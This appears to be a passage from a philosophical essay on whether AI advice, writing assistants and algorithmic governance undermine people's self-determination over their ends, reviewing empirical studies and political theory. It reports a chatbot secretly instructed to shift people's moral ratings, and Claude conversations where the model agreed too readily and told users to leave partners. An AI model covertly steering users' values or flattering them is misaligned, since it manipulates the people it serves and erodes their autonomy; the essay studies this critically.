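Advice that only corrects a patient's facts can change her choice without changing her ends. There is a respectable argument for letting a machine overrule people on facts. If it is right more often than they are, mixing in their own reasons will make them wrong more often. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks this goes too far, because a person may know something the system hasn't considered. He thinks people should normally defer strongly to a system that has proved reliable, but count its output as one reason alongside their own. They should hold back if the question falls outside the area in which the system has been tested, if it shows systematic bias, or if an equally reliable authority disagrees. Both views assume a record of right and wrong answers, which Moor argued could not exist for basic goals. So even if a patient should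 defer to a system about survival rates, it doesn't follow that she should defer to it about how much survival matters.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, claim to have shown a change of the more worrying kind. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated the immorality of short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral conversation. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's rating was above five, and for strictness if it was below.

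When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 about two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, but those figures come from only 26 participants. It is safer to say that the effect lasted than to say, as Teng and colleagues do, that it strengthened over the fortnight, because the later ratings did not differ significantly from the ones participants gave straight after the conversations.

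The study's design makes it harder to establish that the chatbot caused the ratings to change. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway. Someone who hastily rates a scenario 2 will probably choose a rating closer to her usual opinion next time. The average rating hardly changed after neutral conversations, but it combined high and low ratings, so upward and downward drift could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. An experiment in which the chatbot sometimes pushed people away from the middle would be a more convincing test.

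They also infer that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, because the participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. That doesn't quite follow, since a customer can know that a salesman is trying to sell them a car and still like him as much as someone who isn't selling anything.

Even if the chatbot caused the whole change, it may not have changed anyone's values. A participant who came to think that the manager's relative might improve with experience would have lowered her rating without caring less about fairness. The effect on how much punishment participants wanted was weak and inconsistent, which would be a little surprising if they had become stricter or more lenient in general. Teng and colleagues reply that the chatbot's instructions concerned only immorality and that punishment is a separate kind of response. On average, participants'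 ratings of the scenarios also stayed on the same side of the scale's midpoint.

Krügel's dilemma states the facts, so a changed answer is more likely to reflect a change in how someone weighs the five lives against the act of pushing, but it is still an answer about one case. To find out whether a conversation had changed how much the patient values length of life, a researcher would have to keep her beliefs about survival and side effects fixed and offer her other choices between time and comfort that the chatbot had never mentioned. If she now preferred more time in all of them, something about her ends would have changed.

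### Reasons that a machine wrote

Advice is recognizable as advice, but a writing assistant may influence what someone thinks while appearing only to help with the wording. *Reactive Writers* (2026) notes that even a seemingly neutral assistant has to choose which framings, examples and arguments to put forward. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even after the researchers had warned them about the bias. If that result holds up, warning users about bias protects them less than one would hope.

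*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports a study in which 1,501 British adults, representative of the census by age, gender and race, each gave their opinions on three political propositions. The researchers gave a participant's rating, bullet points or own paragraph to Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, which wrote a paragraph meant to express her opinion. They then asked her to edit the paragraph until it did express her opinion. Participants changed the text only 23% of the time, and mostly very slightly.

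People edited the model's paragraph less than 30% of the time for every kind of input, even when the model had seen only a rating and had to come up with all the reasons itself. Some of those who left it unchanged presumably recognised their own views in it. Others may have thought it was good enough for a survey that nobody they knew would read, so leaving a paragraph unchanged doesn't show that someone has adopted the reasons in it.

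It does weaken a safeguard that several proposals rely on, such as having a patient correct and approve the care instructions that the P4 drafts for her. She would have more at stake than these participants did, but if she corrects her draft as rarely as they corrected theirs, her signature will be little evidence that the instructions express her ends.

### What people ask of a chatbot

Experiments can't show how often people hand over their judgement when nobody has asked them to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers who wrote the paper work outside Anthropic.

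They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might persuade her that the forest is scrubland. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into thinking that economic needs should come first. Or it might draft a public comment for her that doesn't reflect what she thinks.

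Transcripts rarely show what someone's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for each of these things. For value judgements, the potential is moderate if a user regularly asks the AI to judge right and wrong, such as whether she is a good person, and severe if she systematically hands moral judgement over to it, for example by saying she trusts only its ethical guidance. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest.

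Severe cases were rare. The most common type, potential distortion of beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, and each of the three types had a rate between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. But at 0.076%, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of that type daily. Rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type, compared with about 5% for health and for society and culture. The figure was under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

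In summaries of the moderate and severe cases, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and Claude labelled partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave. Nearly all the users in the value-judgement cases had asked for Claude's verdict, and few argued with it. Others asked Claude to write their messages to lovers and relatives, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. A few came back to say they regretted it and that "it wasn't me".

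This complicates the objection's picture of a system that displaces someone's self-determination, because these users offered theirs. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference isn't harmful in itself, and give the example of adults who choose relationships in which someone else has authority. But a woman who types "am I wrong?" late at night, after a quarrel, probably hasn't agreed to let the answer replace her own view of her marriage.

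People also seem to like these conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received thumbs up more often than average, for all three types. When there were signs of actual harm, users gave unusually few thumbs up if they seemed to have acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, often because they had come to regret it. But they gave more thumbs up than average if they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still held those beliefs.

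A company that trained its models on approval alone could therefore end up encouraging people to defer. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's own *preference models*, which score replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite deference. Selecting the replies it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were. That is better than rewarding such replies, but a developer who wanted people to think for themselves would need something that discouraged them.

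Sharma and colleagues detected no case in the December sample in which someone had actually made an inauthentic value judgement. This is weak reassurance, because their method could detect such a case only if the user recognised it in the same conversation, and someone whose ends have shifted may, as with value capture, see nothing wrong.

The figures also come from a single provider, whose models and users may differ from those of other providers. The ratings were within one level of human raters' in over 95% of test cases, but there were only four levels, so calling a mild case moderate can count as a match. The scale also favours one side of the dispute. An assistant gets the lowest rating for value judgements only if it helps the user clarify her own values without imposing a judgement. A friend who said "leave him, he's horrible to you" would not meet this standard, though such blunt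 advice is sometimes right. The study is better evidence of how often people ask a machine for such verdicts than of how often doing so harms them.

### What people want to hand over

Surveys suggest that most people want AI to do much, but not all, of the work for them. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. On a scale from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount"), travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support averaged 1.51. Nearly a third of the answers about mental health were "none". Across all tasks, only 15% of answers were "the entire amount".

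Once the researchers had allowed for other factors, people in this survey were no less willing to automate tasks they thought would affect their long-term well-being or identity. Trust in the AI had by far the strongest link with wanting automation. People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted somewhat less of it, but this link was much weaker. In Moor's terms, respondents seem to have paid more attention to competence than to values. However, the analysis compared tasks within the same area of life, so it may have set aside part of the reason people were wary of automation in mental health in general.

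Wheeler and colleagues emphasise that people wanted to stay involved. In written answers about how the AI should do a task, 66% asked for help or collaboration, 48% asked it to carry out the task, and about a quarter asked for both. One person wanted the AI to work autonomously but wanted to "approve and review major changes". Only 8.8% explicitly asked for that sort of control. Many people may have taken their own final say for granted, since the question was about what the AI should do, or they may not have thought about it. The sample was also enthusiastic, with 62% having a positive attitude to AI.

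Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked which adviser people would choose. Their 121 participants, from Britain and the United States, filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas. In one, the user has to decide whether to go to her friend Maya's birthday party or stay at home to prepare a work presentation. For a participant who ranked kindness above achievement, the three advisers would reply like this:

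- The first recommends the party, because being there shows Maya that you care.
- The second also recommends the party, but because it will do your reputation good.
- The third recommends staying at home, because looking after a friendship includes not exhausting yourself.

Participants chose an adviser like the third 40% of the time, the first 31% and the second 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an adviser who shares their values but offers an alternative. That would be good news for decision support, but it seems to conflict with the approval ratings in Sharma's data. Both findings may hold, because people welcome a challenge more easily when they are comparing three replies about someone else's party than when they are upset about their own marriage.

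Another, simpler explanation is that the popular adviser recommended what some participants already wanted to do. Park and colleagues used the questionnaire to work out which option a participant's values favoured, but people with the same values can choose differently. A kind participant with a presentation in the morning might have wanted to stay at home all along.

The participants then imagined using the advisers for new tasks, such as apologising to someone or screening job candidates. They rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult, and in 38% of choices about whom to let act for them in the same tasks. When the task was to draft a reply to a friend, which they could edit before sending, they rejected all three in 27% of choices. Those with stronger priorities among their values were more likely to refuse a consultation or a draft. So people distinguish between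 taking advice and handing over the decision, at least when imagining the choice in advance. Neither survey measured whether they would still do so after six months of using a convenient assistant.

### Approval by habit

People who want the final say over a computer's advice may not use it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes an experiment in which people monitored gauges with an automated aid while doing another task. Of the 40 participants, 39 followed incorrect recommendations despite contradictory evidence that they could have checked. She also cites the US Army's Patriot missile system in Iraq, whose operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft,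 killing three people.

Besides time pressure, a low error rate can also lead people to check a program's advice less carefully. Suppose a program produces good treatment plans 99% of the time and a doctor reviews 200 of them a month. If she checks every plan properly, she will find about two mistakes, and the other 198 checks will seem wasted. Most people in her position would begin to skim. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say that human supervision can turn into a rubber stamp in this way when the machine supplies the framing, the alternatives and the default. They think the important question is whether the human has the time, information, incentives and engagement to contest the result.

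Lawmakers have nevertheless relied heavily on human oversight. In 2022 Ben Green (not the Green who wrote about "enslaved masters") examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies ask, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers shift blame to the human overseers. He proposed requiring agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and then to submit their case to public review.

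Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known rule of this kind. It requires providers to design *high-risk* systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The duty does not apply yet. Under an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, it begins on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as many medical devices, it begins on 2 August 2028.

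Article 14 mentions automation bias, but being aware of a bias doesn't remove it, as the warning about biased writing assistants suggests. The article also mainly concerns the staff who run a system rather than the person whose ends are at stake. A doctor could understand the program's limits, override it whenever it misread a scan, and still leave a weight of 0.7 on length of life in place, because that number doesn't look like a malfunction. A general chatbot that a graduate asks about her career would probably not count as high-risk.

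Cummings reports that people in flight simulations made fewer errors of this kind when they had to justify their strategies and results, which suggests that accountability helps. She also fears that an interface can weaken it by becoming a *moral buffer* that lets people feel distant from what they are doing. A doctor who has to explain to the patient why she is recommending A has a reason to check what the ranking is based on. Accountability does less for the patient, who already bears the consequences and usually doesn't have to justify her choice to anyone.

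Interfaces can also make people think first, through features that designers call *cognitive forcing functions*. One simple version has the user give her own answer before she sees the machine's. According to Wheeler and colleagues, earlier research found that such features reduce overreliance but make a system less convenient or less satisfying to use, whereas explanations can increase reliance without making people's decisions more accurate. A company that follows its approval ratings will therefore be tempted to remove the feature.

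It is also unclear how far these results extend to ends. Researchers can measure overreliance fairly easily when the machine is sometimes wrong, by counting how often people accept its mistakes. But if the patient gives her own weight as 0.5, sees the program's 0.7 and changes her mind, she may have been steered or she may have learned something. Her first answer is still useful, because it lets her see that she has changed her mind and ask herself why.

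### Whether judgement improves or wastes away

People might make each decision well enough with an AI assistant and still gradually become worse at making decisions. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, tests this worry by imagining an AI that does every task perfectly but has no authority to decide what the tasks are for. People would still need to set and revise goals, and to notice when a measure had replaced the purpose it was meant to serve. Yao thinks they learn to do this partly by doing the work they would now hand over. Each task they successfully delegated could remove a chance to practise. Because the essays and reports would keep getting better, nobody would notice the loss until a manager couldn't tell whether an elegant plan served the right goal.

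Like Buijsman and colleagues, Yao distinguishes this from ordinary loss of skill. The distinction is reasonable, but Yao offers a conceptual argument and no data to show whether using AI weakens people's ability to deliberate about ends.

Support from AI could also make people better at deciding for themselves. A patient who has answered good questions about one treatment may ask herself similar questions about the next, just as a student remembers a good tutor's objections. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that AI can show people alternatives they wouldn't otherwise have considered, and can help those who have no access to a professional. Someone who has never had anybody to talk decisions over with may get more practice at deliberating with an assistant than without one.

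There is very little evidence on how repeated delegation to AI affects people's capacity to deliberate. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno conclude that systematic study of the question is "almost entirely absent". Cummings cites research linking too much automation to loss of skill, but it concerns people who monitor machinery. Wheeler and colleagues cite a finding that office workers who have more confidence in AI report putting less effort into critical thinking, but this is self-reported and doesn't show that they have become less able to think critically. Teng's participants returned after two weeks, and Sharma's main data can't be used to follow one person across conversations. The share of interactions with disempowering potential rose during 2025 in Sharma's feedback data, but different people may have been leaving feedback by the end of the year, or users may have become more willing to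 confide.

A useful trial would probably have to last a year or more. Researchers could randomly assign people to an assistant that makes recommendations, an assistant that only asks questions, or no assistant. They could then take the assistants away and watch whether people facing a new and difficult choice look for the facts they lack, notice when two of their aims conflict, and can say what would change their minds. Satisfaction ratings wouldn't measure any of this, and neither would asking people whether they felt in control.

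Until somebody runs such a trial, the claim that AI support trains people to deliberate is as speculative as the claim that it makes them unable to. People still have a practical reason to make some decisions without it. If the support turns out to be harmless, they will have spent a little extra time, whereas a lost habit of thinking about one's ends may be hard to notice and slow to recover.

### The influence of other people

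Defenders of AI advice, like defenders of systems that settle ends, can reply that other people influence a person's choices too. Krügel's experiment partly supports this, since a human-sounding adviser swayed people at least as much as ChatGPT did. If people who follow a moral adviser who gives no reasons still count as choosing for themselves, it would be unfair to say that people who follow ChatGPT's advice do not.

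The reply refutes the view that influence by itself makes a choice inauthentic, but it leaves open whether the two kinds of influence are alike in other ways. Teng and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's influence may last longer, because earlier research found that conformity to other people's views usually fades within about three days. But their own experiment had no human persuader, so they are comparing separate studies of different things. Krügel's experiment had no human advisor either, because ChatGPT wrote the text attributed to the "moral advisor".

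Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno think relying on a chatbot differs from relying on a doctor or a lawyer. People usually hand a professional only part of the decision, they can question the reasoning, and the professional is accountable for bad advice. A chatbot may give a single answer for which nobody is responsible. This contrast is fair if it compares good doctors with careless use of chatbots. But a patient with a domineering father may find it much easier to contradict a program than a person, and she can ask it to argue the other side at any hour without hurting anyone's feelings.

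As with the choice of questions, the larger difference may be that so many people consult the same few systems. A slight bias in a popular model could affect millions. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite controlled studies in which generative AI improved individual pieces of work but made them more alike. They don't claim that people's decisions will also become more alike, since that depends on how similar the models are, how differently people use them and how often people act on the advice.

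Friends also know things that a chatbot usually doesn't. If the woman who asks whether she is wrong asks her sister instead, the sister may have met the husband, may remember what she said about the last one, and may point out that she asks this every November. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude most often risked distorting someone's beliefs by agreeing too readily, and a chatbot given only one side of a quarrel has little basis for disagreeing. Some sisters agree just as readily. A fair test would compare advice from friends and AI assistants on a series of decisions that mattered to the people making them, then check a year later which choices those people still recognised as their own.

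## Whether the objection holds for groups and governments

A patient can hear everyone's advice and then follow her own judgement, but citizens who disagree about how much to spend on prolonging the lives of dying people have to share one budget. Whatever the country decides, some of them will live under an aim they voted against. Most will also have had little to do with the details, since they elect representatives, who leave many decisions to officials.

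For a group, self-determination has to mean that each member has a share in the decision. It can't mean that each member gets the ends they want, because every election would then take it away from millions of people. Someone who loses a vote has still had her share, provided her vote counted as much as anyone else's and she can try to reopen the question later.

Some questions still belong to the individual. If treatments A and B cost the same, a patient who chooses B takes nothing from anyone else. A national vote to give length of life a weight of 0.7 would then be no better a reason for giving her A than a developer's decision to do so. But if A costs ten times as much as B, the weight affects what the health service can do for other people, so she can't expect to set it alone.

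### Habermas on experts and the public

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worried about experts taking over the choice of public aims long before anyone proposed giving that choice to AI. In an essay from the early 1960s, he compared three ways science and politics can work together. In the *decisionistic* model, politicians choose the aims and experts find the means. In the *technocratic* model, experts work out what the situation requires, and politicians do little more than carry it out. Habermas preferred a *pragmatistic* model, which he took partly from Dewey. In this model, experts tell politicians what is possible, which may change what the politicians want, and what people want guides what the experts investigate. He thought this exchange had to go through public discussion.

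Habermas called the place for that discussion the *public sphere*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, it is where private individuals come together to discuss matters of general concern and form public opinion. A technocracy could leave people free to talk but make their discussion pointless, because it would have no effect on decisions.

The democratic form of the objection can be stated like this:

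1. Members of a political community have a claim to an equal share in deciding what it aims at and how much each aim counts.
2. They can have that share through representatives, as long as they can question those representatives and remove them. They don't have to work out how to achieve the aims.
3. If a system settles public aims, neither the members nor anyone they can remove has decided them.
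4. So a system that settles public aims takes away something to which the members have a claim, and a system that only works out means need not do so.

Premise 2 is more permissive than its counterpart in the argument about individuals. A patient loses something if her doctor decides how much weight to give each of her goals without asking her, but a citizen may not lose anything if parliament decides how much weight to give a public goal. Premise 3 is again the weak point, since a parliament might choose the system, look at its results and replace it if the results were bad.

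### A machine that makes better policy

The political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra makes the strongest case against the objection. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, imagines that a society finds a "magical decision box". People give it goals and constraints, and it returns policies. In rigorous tests these policies do much better than those of human experts, but nobody can discover how the box works. Sætra defends using the box, or an AI system like it. He argues that a society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, that the first purpose of politics is to find out what those values are, and that the society should then adopt the policies that serve them best. AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies in some areas, he concludes, and should have the power to do so there.

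Sætra simply stipulates that AI is better, and says readers can ignore the paper until that is true. He wants to know whether the arrangement would be politically harmful even if the policies were good. He considers five possible harms:

- People may need political activity in order to flourish, as Aristotle thought. Sætra replies that few people take much part in politics now, and that more might join in if politics were about basic values and not the details of policy.
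- People may not accept a government in which they don't participate. He answers that they would be equally free to debate society's direction and equally excluded from making policy. They could also help to design the algorithms, as people did for a food donation service whose efficiency and perceived fairness both improved.
- Machines may be incapable of morality. But a ban on machine decisions that affect people's well-being would rule out automatic braking in cars, so he thinks the real issue is who answers for the decisions.
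- Nobody may understand the system's reasoning. Politicians already rely on economists they can't follow, he says, and people can judge a policy by its results.
- Nobody may be accountable. Sætra suggests holding the system's producers responsible, or setting up a human council to control it.

The reply about results works well for traffic lights, where a bad policy causes queues within days. It is much weaker for pensions, where the results may take thirty years to arrive and until then citizens can judge a policy only by the reasons for it. The reply about legitimacy addresses a slightly different question from the one in premise 1. Sætra's objection concerns whether people will regard the government as legitimate, but they might be content with it and still have lost their share in the decision.

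But Sætra's proposal largely meets the democratic objection. He requires that people keep the power to decide democratically on society's fundamental values and its picture of a good society, and that they be able to supervise the system and do without it. His technocrats never choose the goals. Moor could have accepted this arrangement, at least as Sætra describes it.

Values and policies are hard to keep apart, as Johnson suggested about Moor's rule. Suppose citizens vote for prosperity and fairness, and the system finds two tax policies. One raises average income by 3% and leaves child poverty at 12%. The other raises average income by 1% and cuts child poverty to 8%. The vote doesn't determine which is better. If the citizens choose between them, they are making tax policy after all, and if the system chooses, it decides how much each value counts. Sætra himself cites the philosopher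 Arne Næss's view that everything technical is also political.

John Danaher, whose work Sætra discusses, objects to rule by algorithm mainly because it is opaque. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity makes such rule illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. For instance, a family that can't find out why it lost a benefit may have no way to appeal. If this is right, Sætra's defence needs enforceable rights to be given reasons and to appeal more than a system that everyone can understand.

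Sætra doesn't seem eager to see his technocracy built. According to the University of Oslo's summary of a lecture, he thinks that if human involvement in politics matters to people, they may need new and stronger defences of it. The paper works well as a challenge to find them, because someone who defends democracy only by saying that people make better policy has no answer if an AI system does better.

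### How the Habermas Machine works

Other researchers want AI to help people discuss public aims. The best-known attempt is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements a divided group might jointly endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Each member communicates privately with the machine rather than with the other members, as parties to a dispute sometimes do with a mediator who goes from room to room.

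A round on one question lasts about 15 minutes and goes like this:

1. Each member writes a short paragraph giving her opinion, usually with reasons.
2. One language model reads all the opinions and drafts many candidate group statements.
3. A second model, trained on how earlier participants ranked statements, predicts from each member's paragraph how she would rank the candidates.
4. The machine combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes in a ranked-choice election, and shows the group the statements that do best. The voting rule prevents two nearly identical statements from splitting the vote.
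5. The members rank these statements themselves, and each writes a criticism of the winner.
6. The machine drafts new statements using the criticisms, the original opinions and the earlier winner. The members rank those too, and finally choose between the old winner and the new one.

An invented example shows how the simulated election can find a compromise. Five people discuss whether the health service should spend less on drugs that add a few weeks of life and more on care for the dying. Statement P proposes keeping the drugs, Q proposes moving the money to care, and R proposes moving some of it but letting current patients finish their treatment. The model predicts that two members would rank the statements P, R, Q, two would rank them Q, R, P, and the fifth would rank them R, P, Q. R beats P by three votes to two, because the fifth member and the two supporters of Q prefer it. R also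 beats Q by three to two, with the votes of the fifth member and the two supporters of P. So R wins, although only one person ranks it first.

If the model wrongly predicts from the fifth member's paragraph that she prefers P to R, P beats both of the other statements by three to two. If the machine then shows the group only its top choice, the members will never see R. They can object to P in their criticisms, but they can't vote for R.

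### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. The researchers recruited most of them through an online platform without trying to match the population. In the comparison with human mediators, one member of each of 75 groups wrote statements for the others. These mediators received some training and were promised a generous bonus for statements the group preferred. The members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no more likely to include the minority's view. The result is respectable, though the mediators were not professionals and could not revise their statements after criticism.

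Criticism improved the machine's statements. In three sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. People may like a revision because they put effort into it, so the researchers ran a further experiment in which some of the new statements came from a version of the machine that hadn't seen the criticisms. Members ranked the statements that used their criticisms above those that didn't.

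Groups also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in the first set of groups, the share of discussions with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6% by the end. Agreement didn't rise in groups that only read and rated each other's opinions, but it did seem to rise when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the mediation may matter more than whether a human or a machine does it.

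In an analysis of the texts, minority opinions had at least as much weight as the minority's share of the group. Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Still, opinion shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who met online for three weekly sessions in 2023. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't move. The researchers found no significant link between slanted statements and the shifts, but a test on so few discussions could easily miss a modest one. Nobody in this assembly discussed the questions without the machine,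 so the researchers couldn't separate its effect from that of thinking about asylum for a quarter of an hour.

### Agreement on words

Several critics think the machine is designed for the wrong purpose. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but worries about the kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe points out that Habermas himself didn't want discussion organised around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine's design narrows what counts as political and gives people a secondary role.

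The machine's makers can answer part of this. Participants write the opinions and criticisms and vote, and nothing obliges them to approve a statement. A later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), describes the outputs as proposals that people can reject rather than as binding policy. It adds that a useful statement might record that the group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another.

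The more serious problem is that people can agree on a sentence without agreeing on an end. Suppose a thousand citizens discuss the health service and nearly all of them endorse the statement "We should value both the length and the comfort of patients' lives." That statement is compatible with giving length a weight of 0.9 or a weight of 0.2. Somebody in the ministry will have to pick a number, and will be able to say that the public supports it. Finding out that the citizens were split over one expensive drug would have been more useful to them and to the ministry.

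Tessler and colleagues recognise the danger of bland statements, particularly in large groups. They suggest dividing a thousand residents into 100 tables of ten and finding common ground at each table, then within each of ten clusters of tables, and finally across the clusters. Residents could check the statement at every level, an advantage over a single summary of a thousand opinions. But if one person at each table holds the same unusual view, it may get only a brief mention in the 100 table statements and then be left out of the ten cluster statements, even though 100 people hold it.

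Predicting agreement seems to support deliberation when it helps a group decide which drafts to consider, and to replace deliberation when the prediction is used instead of a vote. The Habermas Machine mostly uses predictions to help choose drafts. *Habermolt* (2026) goes further. It observes that AI mediators speed up the mediator's work but still require participants to read, write and come back, so it explores delegating the deliberation itself to AI representatives. This would make it possible to consult everyone about everything, but people would no longer read criticisms they hadn't thought of and change their minds.

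There is little supporting evidence from real politics. The original team ran the 200-person replication itself, and Tessler and colleagues still list as open questions whether people would take part in good faith when the stakes were real and whether the machine could keep their trust in a political fight. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. An assembly could therefore reach agreement among people who are comfortable with AI without representing those who stayed away.

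### Keeping language models out of the vote

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions, though they may help people discuss politics. They judge proposals by six functions of democracy: treating citizens as equals, letting them authorise and hold to account those who act for them, giving them a part in public life, reconciling people whose interests conflict, changing what people want through contact with one another, and pooling what they know.

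Their main argument is about reconciling people to decisions they opposed. Someone who loses a majority vote can see exactly how she lost, which gives her a reason to put up with the result. If a language model produces the consensus, she can't inspect how the model reached it, can't be sure that nobody tampered with it, and might get a different answer by running it again. They conclude that procedures for settling conflicts should be fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable, and that language models don't meet these criteria.

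This applies only partly to the Habermas Machine. Its drafting and predictions are obscure, but it counts its simulated votes by a published rule and then asks the members themselves to vote. It applies fully to systems that predict a citizen's vote and cast it for her. Lazar and Manuali also object to those systems for reasons that would hold even if the predictions were perfect. Such systems take a person's preferences from an initial survey and treat them as fixed, so she never meets an opponent who might change them. She also can't develop civic virtue by having software take part in politics for her, which is a loss on Tasioulas's account of participation too.

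They doubt that democracies are short of compromise proposals, and suspect that the experiments went well because the participants, like jurors, had little personal stake in the outcome. Both points are plausible, but neither is established. Negotiators sometimes get stuck because they can't find wording that everyone will accept, which counts against the first point. An experiment on a real dispute, such as where a town should put its new waste plant, could test the second.

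Lazar and Manuali are more hopeful about using language models in public discussion outside parliaments and elections. The models could help someone who struggles with the national language understand a proposed law, or rank social media posts by something other than how angry they make people. Lazar and Manuali admit that today's models aren't yet trustworthy enough for this work. But on Habermas's account, public discussion is also where citizens form their aims. A program that miscounted votes would cause a scandal, but a chatbot that slightly favoured one side in ten million conversations about housing might affect an election result more, even if every vote were counted correctly.

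### What governments have done

Governments have so far mostly used AI for tasks that don't involve setting aims. In May 2025 the British government announced that Consult, a tool built by its own staff, had analysed responses from more than 2,000 people to a Scottish Government consultation on regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The tool identified themes and sorted the responses by theme, and officials checked its work. The government said the results were almost the same as the officials' own.

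Consult could affect aims even though it neither set them nor drafted options, because ministers who read a list of themes will think about what is on it. Lazar and Manuali cite evidence that language models summarise common points well but tend to miss rare ones. They also cite an earlier attempt to summarise public comments for a US agency, in which language models often changed the meaning slightly. If three of the 2,000 people had described the same unusual injury, a tool that missed all three would still have agreed with the officials in almost every case.

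In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to help review the social media accounts of student visa holders, and would cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. Elected politicians and their appointees chose the aim of this policy, and the system helps carry it out. But somebody has to define "support", as the supplier of the hiring software had to define "fair". A post that praises an attack is easy to classify, and one that mourns children killed in Gaza should be, but many posts lie in between. The students can't vote in American elections, so they would have no say in the definition even if it were decided in a perfectly democratic way.

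An older American case shows a better way to put public priorities into software. Tessler and colleagues describe how patients, doctors and other members of the public argued about the formula that allocates donated kidneys. The earlier formula counted time on the waiting list and the extra years of life a patient could expect. One objection was that this might be unfair to the elderly. Its replacement weighs ten considerations. The software now applies priorities that people argued over in public, as the objection requires. However, the process took 20 years, and patients were waiting for kidneys throughout.

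### Whether elected officials are any different

A defender of machine rule can argue that ministers choose ends for other people every day, usually without asking them. If citizens keep their self-determination when a health minister decides how much an extra month of life is worth, it isn't obvious why they should lose it when a program makes that decision.

Voters can remove the minister but can't directly remove a program. This matters less than it seems to, because elections involve dozens of issues, few people have ever changed their vote over the value of an extra month, and a parliament can replace a program. But a minister's choices tend to come up for review when she leaves office, and a program's may not. A government that won an election by promising more money for hospices could inherit software that gives length of life a weight of 0.7, and run it for years because nobody thought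 to check.

A minister also has to give parliament reasons for her choice. She may be evasive or give reasons that aren't her real ones, but her opponents can quote them back to her if she decides the next case differently. A chatbot can produce a fluent justification for any weighting of competing aims in a few seconds, but it has no record to protect, and the justification may not describe what led to the weighting. If the minister reads the justification and adopts it as her own, she can be held to it. She is then in the same position as a minister who took advice from a civil servant, unless she has got into the habit of approving whatever the program sends her.

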